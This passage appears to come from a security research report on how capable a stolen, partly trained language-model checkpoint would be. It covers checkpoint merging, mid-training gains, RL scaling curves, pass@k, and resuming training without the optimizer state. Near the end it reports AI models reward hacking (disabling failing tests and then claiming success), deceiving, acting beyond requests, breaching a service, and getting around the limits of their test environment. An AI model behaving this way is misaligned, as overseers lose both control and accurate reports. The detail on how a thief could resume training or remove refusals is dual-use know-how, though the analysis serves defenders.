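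Nvidia's results show the limits of merging checkpoints as a substitute for learning rate decay. During the constant phase of the Nemotron run, merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than unmerged ones on an average of 12 benchmarks. This slightly overstates the gain, because Nvidia tried three merging windows each time and reported the best. The advantage shrank once the learning rate began to decay and had largely disappeared by the end. In tests on a smaller model, merging beat a decay of roughly 500 billion tokens but showed no advantage over decays of 1 and 1.5 trillion.

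Merging therefore seems to imitate a short decay better than a long one. It also can't add anything from data the model has not seen. In the Nemotron run, both the data quality and the learning rate differed between the first 20 trillion tokens and the last 5 trillion, and averaging earlier checkpoints would not reproduce the effect of the later data.

A developer who tests a raw checkpoint for dangerous abilities during a run will tend to underestimate what the weights can do, because anyone who copies two or more checkpoints can merge them into a more capable model. Merging before testing takes little compute and gives a more realistic estimate. Nvidia merged checkpoints for a similar reason, to judge how good its model was without doing separate decay runs.

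### What mid-training adds

The evidence so far suggests that a halted model is close to a finished one in capability, but scores from before and after mid-training suggest a larger gap.

Mid-training is a very small part of most runs. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 days. Mid-training then took about a day and a half, in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, which the team merged. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, which included many long documents, took another day. The smaller Olmo 3 7B was trained in three similar stages of 5.93 trillion, 100 billion and 50 billion tokens. The mid-training data included mathematics, code, questions and answers, instructions and worked examples of reasoning.

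How2Bench is a useful measure of progress across these stages because it tests something people want from a model. To build it, Chang, Lo and colleagues (*How2Everything*, 2026) collected 7,000 practical procedures from the web, on subjects from cooking to car travel. The model being tested writes out the steps, and a second model checks them for any mistake serious enough to make the procedure fail. The score is the percentage of procedures without such a mistake. The grading model agreed with the majority of human judges in 80.5% of test cases, so small differences in score don't mean much.

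| Model | 10% of pretraining | 20% | 60% | 80% | End of pretraining | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.7 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 10.4 | 22.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 12.3 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 17.7 | 35.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.0 | 17.8 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 21.6 | 24.9 |

Scores rise quickly early in pretraining and slowly later, as the loss formula suggests. After 60% of its pretraining data, OLMo 2 7B had four fifths of its final pretraining score, and Olmo 3 7B had already matched its own. But mid-training doubled the scores of both OLMo 2 models. A thief who took OLMo 2 7B's checkpoint from 80% of the way through pretraining would have had a model with 85% of its final pretraining score, but only 40% of its score after mid-training.

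Learning to give answers in the expected form, rather than knowing more, probably explains only a small part of that jump. At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 7B got the number of steps wrong about 10% of the time, and mid-training reduced this to about 6%. Such errors are too rare to account for a rise of 12 points.

Mid-training had a much smaller effect in the newer generation. Olmo 3 7B gained only 3.3 points. Chang and colleagues report that Olmo 3 32B rose from 31.0 before mid-training to 38.3 afterwards, but the 31.0 seems to come from a checkpoint at about 88% of pretraining. In a second set of their results, which includes the final pretraining checkpoint and has slightly different scores throughout, the model rose from 32.3 to 35.2. Mid-training therefore probably added closer to 3 points than 7.

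A plausible reason is that the Olmo 3 team had improved its pretraining data, so the model learned more of this skill earlier. At the end of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B scored twice as high as OLMo 2 7B. If other developers are also using better data earlier in training, a checkpoint from the middle of a run will be more capable than one would expect from the OLMo 2 figures. There is some sign that Nvidia is doing this, since it included question-and-answer and reasoning data in the pretraining mixture of Nemotron 3 Super.

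### Why average loss can miss a late gain in one skill

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an important skill may affect only a tiny part of that text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a particular skill, and late in the run the model's loss on those tokens falls by 1.0, which makes the correct token almost three times as likely. The average loss falls by only 0.001. In the Chinchilla example, that is a tenth of the difference in loss between training on 80% and 100% of the data, which is too small to notice on a graph.

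Long tasks make the problem worse. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the task about 8% of the time. At 98% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time. These figures assume the steps are independent, which real steps are not, but the general effect shows up on How2Bench. Across seven models, each additional step reduced the odds that a procedure had no serious mistakes by about a fifth.

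Chang and colleagues also compared the skill directly with a form of loss. For each of five OLMo runs, they ranked nine checkpoints by score and again by how well the model predicted the correct steps. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 for the smallest model, which has one billion weights, but only 0.23 for OLMo 2 32B and 0.48 for Olmo 3 32B. With only nine checkpoints per run, a few close scores can change the rankings, but the two largest models had the weakest correlations.

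Loss can also fall without much gain in skill. In another experiment, the team repeated certain web pages up to ten times in the mid-training of Olmo 3 7B. Perplexity (e raised to the loss) on those pages fell from 10.4 to 1.4, so the model had nearly memorised them, but its score on procedures from the same pages rose only from 14.0 to 16.5.

The clearest evidence that skills can come apart late in training is from the Olmo 3 team's trials of different mid-training data. The trials used the same amount of data, 100 billion tokens, but in different mixtures:

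| Data in mid-training | Mathematics | Code | Science questions | Other multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text and questions, no mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, no general questions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 77.4 |

The model scored about three times as high on code with the technical mixture as with the general one, and more than twice as high on mathematics, but it did somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions. Someone who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the technical data had damaged the model.

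Even much less data can have this effect. In a trial with only 5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of pretraining, adding synthetic reasoning problems raised the HumanEval score from 7.9 to 19.5, compared with training on web text alone, but lowered the MMLU score from 55.2 to 53.7. Qi and colleagues similarly found that a model with one billion weights solved 19.3% of school-level word problems after 50 billion tokens of mathematical text and some fine-tuning, against 6.0% without the mathematical text. Its general language scores declined.

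These gains come partly from practice on problems like those in the tests. For one dataset, the Olmo 3 team generated 100 problems in the style of each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The team removed copies of benchmark questions from the mid-training data, but practice on similar problems will still raise scores more than general mathematical ability.

None of the benchmarks in these papers measures a dangerous skill. Coding is probably the closest, since finding and exploiting software flaws depends on it, and it is also among the skills that improved most in mid-training. A nearly flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a model's hacking ability has stopped improving, or that a checkpoint from before mid-training is as dangerous as the final model.

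### How far small models can stand for frontier ones

The findings about decay and merging seem the safest to generalise. They hold across several developers and very different model sizes, and Nvidia's 25-trillion-token run is comparable in length to the run for a trillion-weight model such as MiMo-V2.6-Pro. In ByteDance's tests, merging improved HumanEval scores somewhat more for the 100-billion-weight model than for the 13-billion-weight one. There is no obvious reason why merging would stop working at a trillion weights.

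Frontier models may gain more than this from the second half of pretraining. Larger models can learn more, but may need more data before they outperform smaller ones. Qi and colleagues found this at a small scale. After 80 billion tokens of pretraining and identical further training, their models with one and four billion weights scored 14.1% and 13.2% on mathematics. With 160 billion tokens of pretraining, the smaller model scored 14.2% and the larger one 26.4%. A checkpoint from halfway through the larger model's pretraining, given the same further training, would therefore have reached only half the final mathematics score.

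Whether a frontier model would still be at that stage halfway through its run depends on which weights one counts. The four-billion-weight model improved as its training went from 20 to 40 tokens per weight, and most current models train on far more. But many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token. MiMo-V2.6-Pro saw about 29 tokens for each of its weights, or about 700 for each weight in use at any one time. Researchers have not settled which ratio matters more for late gains.

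We also can't use small models to learn at what point in training a much larger model gains a skill that small models never gain. A model with a billion weights, for example, can't find flaws in a browser even when fully trained. Most of the skills that safety researchers worry about are probably ones that only the largest models have.

For security, it may be more relevant to compare a partial checkpoint with the developer's previous model than with the planned one, because a thief only needs a model good enough to be dangerous. If a new run uses four times the compute of the last one, then halfway through, the new model has already had twice as much pretraining compute as its predecessor. It still lacks mid-training and post-training, and the benefit of further training depends on how far pretraining has got. Chang and colleagues found that the same RL recipe improved late checkpoints of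 Olmo 3 7B far more than early ones. But if the predecessor was already close to a dangerous level, a half-trained successor could plausibly exceed that level after comparable later training.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta used Llama 4 Behemoth as a teacher for a smaller model, Llama 4 Maverick, before Behemoth had finished training. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025), a post from April 2025, announced the release of Maverick and another smaller model and described Behemoth as still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion weights and used 288 billion of them for each token.

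Distillation trains a smaller model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone, which shows only the token that came next. Meta did much of this while Behemoth was still being pretrained, so Maverick was learning from an incomplete model. Meta said distillation substantially improved Maverick's quality.

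Meta also wrote that Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Those results are weaker evidence about pretraining checkpoints, because Meta chose which benchmarks to present and the version it tested had probably been through some post-training already. The same post describes fine-tuning and RL for Behemoth. Behemoth's use as a teacher is better evidence, because it began while pretraining was still under way. A thief who had copied Behemoth at that point could also have used it to improve a smaller model, without finishing the large one.

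## How capable is a checkpoint taken partway through reinforcement learning?

A developer that halts a run during RL has finished pretraining and mid-training, so a thief would get a complete base model plus whatever RL had added by then. The weights already include the late gains in mathematics and coding that a pretraining checkpoint can lack. Three of the four pauses in 2026 affected RL, so this is also the most realistic case. What the thief would miss depends on how much of the benefit of RL comes late in a run, and on whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it has.

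### How fast the gains arrive

The best public evidence on timing is from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion weights learning to solve mathematics problems. They first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. During RL, it made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Every 100 steps, the team tested the model on 1,000 similar problems held back from training and recorded its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct.

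Plotted against the logarithm of the compute used, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve. It rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after an amount of RL compute C.
- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, A − R₀.
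- B sets how steep the curve is.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. The curve the team fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. The fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and M = 10,909 GPU-hours.

Setting B to 1 simplifies the curve, making the share of the possible gain 1/(1 + M/C). A run planned for C = 4M would end with 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%, of the possible gain. If the developer stopped it halfway, at C = 2M, it would have 1/(1 + ½), or 67%, which is five sixths (83%) of the full run's gain. With the measured B of 1.70, the halted run would have 84% of the full run's gain.

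The longest run did even more of its learning early, because it continued to about nine times M. The table shows how much of the planned gain a checkpoint would have at different points, calculated from the formula:

| Share of planned compute used | Share of planned gain, example ending at 4M | Share of planned gain, 100,000-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 47% |
| 25% | 63% | 82% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% |
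| 75% | 94% | 99% |

These are shares of the improvement from RL, and the model could already do a lot before RL began. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, went from 58.4 to 72.6 on the DeepSWE benchmark during RL. If its gain had followed the pattern in the simple example, a checkpoint from halfway through would have scored about 70.

A halfway checkpoint has a smaller share of the planned gain if the developer plans to stop while the model is still improving quickly. If a run is due to end at M, with B at 1.70, the checkpoint would have slightly less than half of that gain. Developers don't publish where their runs end on this curve, and one that is short of chips might well choose to end early. Five sixths is therefore a reasonable guess for a long run but could be much too high for a short one.

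A checkpoint from the middle of RL also avoids the main handicap of one from the middle of pretraining, which is that it has missed the learning-rate decay at the end. Khatri and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so their last checkpoint had no advantage from decay over the earlier ones. If a developer does lower the rate towards the end of RL, a thief with an earlier checkpoint would presumably have slightly more to make up.

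Larger models seem to need less RL to become useful. The same team trained Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion weights for each token and has many more in total. It overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a higher fitted ceiling, at 0.71. A frontier model stopped early in RL could likewise outperform a smaller model that finished it.

### When the curve would mislead

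The formula assumes that the model and the training problems stay the same throughout. Frontier developers train on a much wider range of tasks than mathematics, and may not introduce them all at once. *Nemotron 3 Super*, for instance, credits a broader set of RL environments and more training in multi-step tool use for large improvements in software engineering and terminal use over an earlier Nvidia model.

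Suppose the run in the example trains on mathematics in its first half and on long coding tasks in its second. At the halfway point, the model has made two thirds of the possible gain in mathematics but has gained nothing in coding, except any skill that carries over from mathematics. Someone who stole it for its coding ability would miss most of what the run was meant to add. If the order were reversed, stopping halfway would do little to protect the coding ability. The order of tasks can therefore matter more than the share of compute already used.

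Long tasks also tend to move the midpoint later. When Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit for each attempt from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000, the midpoint, M, rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, and the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645. An AI agent may work on one task for hours, so its gains could come later still, but the team left RL for agents to future work.

Not every run improves smoothly. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts ran over the length limit. In a run like that, an earlier checkpoint can be better than the latest one. Some runs with small batches also stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising, so the late gains in pass rate were less valuable than they appeared.

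The pass rate's most important limitation for assessing theft is that it is an average. It rises by the same amount whether the model becomes more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve or starts solving problems it never could. A thief can compensate for poor reliability by running the model more times, but not for a missing ability.

### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

Researchers have argued about this question since at least 2025. Their main tool is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures ordinary performance, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

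RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 1% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 1%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it would solve about 92 of them. After RL, the model solves 70 of the problems on 60% of its attempts and never solves the other 30. This raises its pass@1 to 42% and lowers its pass@256 from about 92% to 70%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after RL on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the original versions overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model was ahead by about 9 percentage points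 at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, RL raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the success rate with 256 attempts fell.

A model given hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, so the team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by correct reasoning. The pattern also held in coding, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the sample of reasoning was small.

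A plausible cause is the way in which common RL methods learn from a group of attempts. If attempt i receives reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The training code makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on exactly the problems that would require a new ability.

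Training on easier problems can help a model learn to solve problems it almost never solves at first. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 0.16% chance of containing a success. If practice on related problems raises the success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to 15%, and the model can start to learn from the problem directly. During a long training run, this might happen for some problems only near the end, long after most of the gain in average performance.

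Supporters of prolonged RL think shorter experiments missed its effects. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and credit it with finding solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from the same project, reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But gains in ordinary scores don't establish that RL added new abilities, since using existing abilities more reliably would also raise them. The model had also learned from a much stronger one before RL began, which may have given it abilities that RL then brought out.

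Results from 2026 narrow the argument but don't settle it. Cai and colleagues ran ordinary RL on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and pass@256 fell by 0.5 points on average. They then tried a three-round method. In each round, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve, gave it a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and ran RL on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models. Two of the three tests have only 30 problems each, so the results for individual models are noisy, but the average gain is large.

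This suggests that a little outside help can get RL past the limit. It is weaker evidence that RL can do so alone, because the new problem-solving methods may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation from a stronger model expands what a model can solve.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, also found that RL mostly sharpened existing behaviour. Most of the change was at the few points in an answer where no continuation had been clearly the most likely. The guide limits this conclusion to the methods it tested, which did not include full-length prolonged training.

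Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no single answer because it depends on the base model. Qu asks whether the model ever produces a full solution within a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each of the skills involved separately. That gives three cases:

- If the model sometimes produces full solutions, RL can make them more frequent.
- If it has the separate skills but can't combine them, it needs training in combining them.
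- If it lacks some of the skills, it has to acquire those before RL can do much.

Qu tested the idea only on artificial tasks and three small models, but it fits the other results fairly well. It is also consistent with *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review that calls the dispute unresolved and suggests RL may unlock new behaviour near the limit of what a base model can do.

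For short RL runs on problems with a single checkable answer, the evidence suggests that RL mainly brings out abilities the model already has. The evidence is much less clear for long frontier runs in which the model acts as an agent. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might take a model beyond its existing abilities. The experiments on both sides also used models far smaller than frontier models. Frontier models have more abilities for RL to bring out, and probably more that it can combine.

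### What the dispute means for a stolen base model

If RL mainly brings out existing abilities, a thief who takes only the base model already has most of the abilities that matter. Halting the run partway through RL, or even before RL starts, would then make the model less convenient to use without removing its dangerous abilities. An earlier checkpoint might even solve a wider range of problems than the final one if the thief made many attempts at each.

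Making many attempts helps only if the thief can tell which ones succeeded. This is easy for a program that has to pass tests, but harder for a research plan, because a person might have to read hundreds of bad plans to find one that works. Attempts can also have consequences outside the thief's computers, such as alerting the target of an attack. For some purposes, pass@256 therefore overstates how useful a base model would be.

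It is also weak evidence about very long tasks. If RL raised a base model from 80% to 98% per step on the 50-step task described earlier, its success rate on the whole task would go from about one in 70,000 to about one in three. For practical purposes, only the later model can do such a task, because most thieves could not make 70,000 attempts at it, even if RL added no ability in the sense that the base model could already do every step.

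*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses "capability expansion" only for problems that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. This definition is useful for studying RL but too strict for judging theft. Yue and colleagues note that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries. A security assessment needs a limit on attempts based on how much computing power a particular thief could use.

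If RL does add abilities, the theft of a base model is less dangerous, and stopping a run before RL would do more to limit the harm from a theft. The thief would have to do the missing training or settle for what the base model can do. A checkpoint from partway through RL would have some of the new abilities, though perhaps not the hardest ones. It could have five sixths of the average gain and still lack a skill that would have emerged in the last tenth of the run.

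A developer can't safely assume either view when deciding what to protect. Before concluding that the weights are harmless, it could test the base model with many attempts per task, then test it again after a short period of RL. Ordinary tests with one attempt per task would tend to miss abilities that a thief could bring out later.

### What an unfinished model lacks

OpenAI acknowledges that an unfinished model may not have completed its safety training. Such a model would presumably refuse less often, much like a helpful-only model. OpenAI lists training its models to refuse harmful requests as one of its protections against misuse in cybersecurity.

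A checkpoint from the middle of RL may already have some safety training. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was applying its main alignment methods across more stages of RL for its most capable models. These methods penalise unsafe behaviour and train models to be honest about their actions and limitations. A stolen checkpoint from such a run might refuse some requests. But a thief who has the weights can train the model further to remove refusals, so they are weak protection even in a finished model, and a checkpoint without them mostly saves the thief some work.

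Missing safety training can also make a model less useful to a thief, because alignment training covers more than refusals. OpenAI's August post warns about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the intended task. Such a model might disable a failing test instead of fixing the program, then report success. A thief, like any other user, would have to check its work.

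A base model without post-training is unreliable in a more basic way. Yue and colleagues found that base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers when the prompt contained no examples, although they still solved difficult problems when given enough attempts. This problem is probably small by the middle of RL. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on worked examples before RL starts, as both Xiaomi and Khatri and colleagues did, and RL then gives the model a good deal of practice at completing tasks.

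GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, is the best evidence that a highly capable model can also be hard to direct. Ray reports that OpenAI had described Astra as state of the art in software engineering and cybersecurity, among other fields. But according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. If a model due for release within weeks had these faults, a checkpoint from the middle of RL could easily have them too.

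Other incidents involved unreleased models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach of Hugging Face to an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra. OpenAI has also described a model built for long tasks that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its test environment, sometimes by looking for ways around them. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

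It is less clear how much this would trouble a thief. These models broke their developer's limits, often while pursuing an assigned task, and a thief might welcome a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle. Deception and unrequested actions are more of a problem because they could waste the thief's computing power or draw attention to the theft. The thief could still use the model for work that is easy to check, such as writing code that has to pass a test.

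An earlier checkpoint may behave as well as the finished model, or better. Models learn reward hacking through RL, so a checkpoint from early in the run has had less training in which to learn it. If the developer corrects reward hacking only near the end of RL, the worst-behaved checkpoints may be those from just before the correction, which would also be among the most capable.

A well-staffed state agency could probably work around many of these faults by checking results and training the model further. A small criminal group would find that harder and might prefer a finished but less capable model. But a stolen model that its user can't fully control could still do serious damage, including damage the thief never intended. The developer would have no way to monitor it or shut it down.

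## Does a thief need the optimizer state and the data pipeline?

A thief can run a stolen model with the weights alone, but to improve an unfinished model they would have to continue its training. The optimizer state makes up most of a full checkpoint, but a thief could resume training without it with little setback. Choosing the wrong learning rate can do more harm than losing the optimizer state. The original training data is the hardest part to replace, mainly because of the selected data and RL tasks used in the later stages.

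### How quickly the optimizer state fades

Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, tested how much training depends on each of the two averages Adam uses to set the direction and size of weight updates. While pretraining a model with 60 million weights, they randomly skipped updates to one of the averages. Training became much less stable when the average of gradients was out of date, while an outdated average of squared gradients only gradually worsened the final loss.

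Neither average usually holds much history. Adam multiplies the old value by a coefficient, β, at every step, so the share of the starting value that remains after n steps is βⁿ:

| Coefficient | Left after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Steps until less than 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | almost nothing | 44 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | almost nothing | 90 |
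| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 4,600 |

Developers of large language models often set Adam's decay rates to 0.9 for the running average of the gradients and 0.95 for the running average of their squares. At these rates, less than 1% of either average's starting value remains after 100 steps, and training runs last many thousands of steps. With Adam's original default of 0.999 for the squares, the starting value lasts much longer.

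A thief without the optimizer state could restart it from zero, because Adam corrects for an empty start. Suppose the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.95 and a weight's first gradient is g. After one step the averages are 0.1g and 0.05g². The correction divides them by 0.1 and 0.05, which gives g and g², so the weight moves by exactly the learning rate, however small its gradient was. Updates in the middle of a run are smaller because gradients from different batches partly cancel out. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) puts their typical size at about 0.22 times the learning rate. The first step after losing the state is therefore four or five times as large as usual, and its direction depends on a single batch.

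This fits a warning in *LLMTailor* that leaving out the optimizer state can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. Engineers can reduce these effects by starting at a very low learning rate and raising it gradually, though skipping this step may not matter much. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) restarted a small model at the full learning rate. The loss spiked at first, but after 50 billion tokens the abrupt start had made no significant difference.

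### Tests with and without the saved state

The most direct test is in an appendix to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024). The team took a model with 405 million weights, already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and trained two copies of it on 40 billion tokens of SlimPajama, another public collection. One copy kept its AdamW averages and the other started with them at zero. Their losses differed slightly at first but were similar by the end, and the team attributed the remaining difference to chance.

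The model was very small by current standards, and the team used only AdamW with the fast-fading coefficients and didn't repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Both copies switched to new data and had their learning rate raised at the start, which could have hidden a smaller disturbance from the missing state. So the test is better evidence about restarting training in a new way, which a thief would probably do, than about reproducing the original run exactly.

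Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, found the same at a much larger scale. They continued training an Nvidia model with 15 billion weights that had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. Loading the saved optimizer state made a negligible difference to benchmark accuracy. They give no figures for this comparison, and even 15 billion weights is far from a trillion, but how the averages fade doesn't depend on the size of the model.

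Topollai and Choromanska wiped both of the optimizer's running averages every 1,000 steps while pretraining a model with 100 million weights. After about 20 resets, the final loss was 3.161, against 3.155 without them. When they stored the averages in 16 bits instead of 32, the resets lowered the loss from 3.181 to 3.158. Small changes to a low-precision average tend to be lost in rounding, so the average goes stale until a reset makes it responsive again. Their analysis assumes the slow coefficient of 0.999 for the average of squared gradients, so losing the state seems to do little harm in that case too.

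Losing the optimizer state can measurably worsen a model. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, studied training on satellites and other hardware that regularly loses power. A small language model that lost its AdamW state at every interruption during fine-tuning ended with a perplexity of 25.6, against 24.9 when it kept the state. But those interruptions were frequent and the training was short, whereas a thief would lose the state only once and the model would have much longer to recover.

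*MISA* (2025), by contrast, whose method trains one part of a model at a time, found that discarding the optimizer's running averages at each switch between parts made no significant difference to fine-tuning and improved pretraining. The team could not really explain this result.

The evidence for Muon is less direct. Muon has no average of squared gradients, so anyone who switches between AdamW and Muon has to do without at least part of the old state. If the state were important, switching should cause lasting harm. Two papers from May 2026 did find a penalty:

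- In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), fine-tuning with Muon reduced an Adam-pretrained model's perplexity to 71.9% of its starting value, compared with about 71.0% when the team stayed with Adam.
- *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models forget less of their earlier training when the optimizer stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues tested switching optimizers more thoroughly on models with 1.2 billion weights. In continued pretraining, keeping the same optimizer helped slightly at a fixed learning rate, but the advantage disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each combination of optimizers. During fine-tuning on examples, keeping the same optimizer reduced forgetting but did not improve benchmark scores. Learning-rate tuning doesn't fully explain the perplexity result, because that team had also tried several learning rates, but a difference of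 one percentage point would hardly matter to a thief.

Xiaomi switched from AdamW to a variant of Muon at the start of mid-training, which is some evidence that losing much of the old optimizer state does not do serious damage at the trillion-weight scale. The company would probably not have switched otherwise.

The answer is less certain for RL because there seems to be no direct test of a run that stops halfway. RL runs have fewer steps, so a slow-fading average would cover a larger part of the run. But a thief could still rebuild most of that average within a few thousand steps. They could also replace the 4-byte master copy by converting the 2-byte weights, losing only the digits that rounding had removed.

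### Raising the learning rate again

A finished run normally ends at a very low learning rate. Training the model much further requires raising the rate again, which undoes part of the benefit of lowering it.

Gupta and colleagues showed this on a model with 410 million weights that had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They raised the learning rate and continued on the same data, to rule out new data as the cause of any setback. The loss rose, and the model had not recovered after another 50 billion tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that raising the rate to its original peak increased the loss by up to 0.1, and raising it to twice the peak increased it by up to 0.2. For comparison, the last 90% of the data lowered the loss by about 0.15 in the Chinchilla example, although that model was much larger.

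Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, give a formula that accounts for the setback:

L = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

- L is the loss at a given step.
- S₁ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, which is roughly how far the weights have moved.
- S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen. Each fall takes effect gradually, and a rise counts as a negative fall.
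- L₀, A, C and α are constants fitted to real training runs.

For one small model, the fitted values were L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.55 and C = 0.411. After 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, S₁ is 4. Lowering the rate almost to zero eventually brings S₂ to 0.2, which reduces the loss by 0.08. If someone then raises the rate to its old level, S₂ returns to zero and the loss goes up by the same 0.08. Another 20,000 steps at this rate double S₁ to 8 but lower the loss by only 0.06, so after twice as much training, the model is still slightly worse than before the rate went up. The benefit of the extra training shows only when the rate falls a second time.

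The setback is therefore probably temporary if the thief can run another full decay. Gupta and colleagues concluded that their models could not recover on the same data, but they seem to have tested only the first 50 billion tokens of a schedule that reached its lowest learning rate at 240 billion. They ran the whole schedule on new data, where the models with a raised learning rate ended up better than both a model trained from scratch and one whose rate stayed constant.

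Parmar and colleagues instead recommend starting at the original run's final learning rate and lowering it to a hundredth of that value. When they continued training their 15-billion-weight model for 300 billion tokens, this schedule worked best, and every schedule that began by raising the rate reduced accuracy.

The amount of new training probably explains the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues doubled the data their model had trained on, using a different collection. Parmar and colleagues added less than 4%, nearly all of it from the original sources. A low learning rate is enough when a model needs only a little more training, but extensive further training requires a higher one.

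A run that stops partway through pretraining mostly avoids the problem, because its learning rate has not finished falling. The thief can continue training at the current rate and lower it later. Ibrahim and colleagues tried something similar, training models with 405 million weights on three sets of 100 billion tokens. In the runs that held the learning rate constant between sets, they discarded the optimizer state before each new set. The loss jumped each time but recovered immediately.

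DeepSeek did much the same on a far larger scale in 2024. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the company took a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 from before the learning-rate decay and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens. The model became much better at coding and kept most of its language ability.

A halted pretraining run leaves a kind of checkpoint so useful that Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, ask developers to publish it, along with the optimizer state. They trained models with 150 million weights on a specialised subject, such as mathematics, using a small amount of data. A restart with empty optimizer averages and a raised learning rate needed 2.8 to 9.9 times as much of this data as one continuous schedule to reach the same loss. The two approaches also used differently shaped schedules, and Kotha and Liang didn't test the missing averages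 separately. Given the other experiments, the learning rate probably explains most of the difference.

A thief without the schedule would have to choose a learning rate. The configuration files and logs normally record the original rate, but a thief without them could probably find a suitable one by running short trials at several rates.

### What a thief could replace with public data

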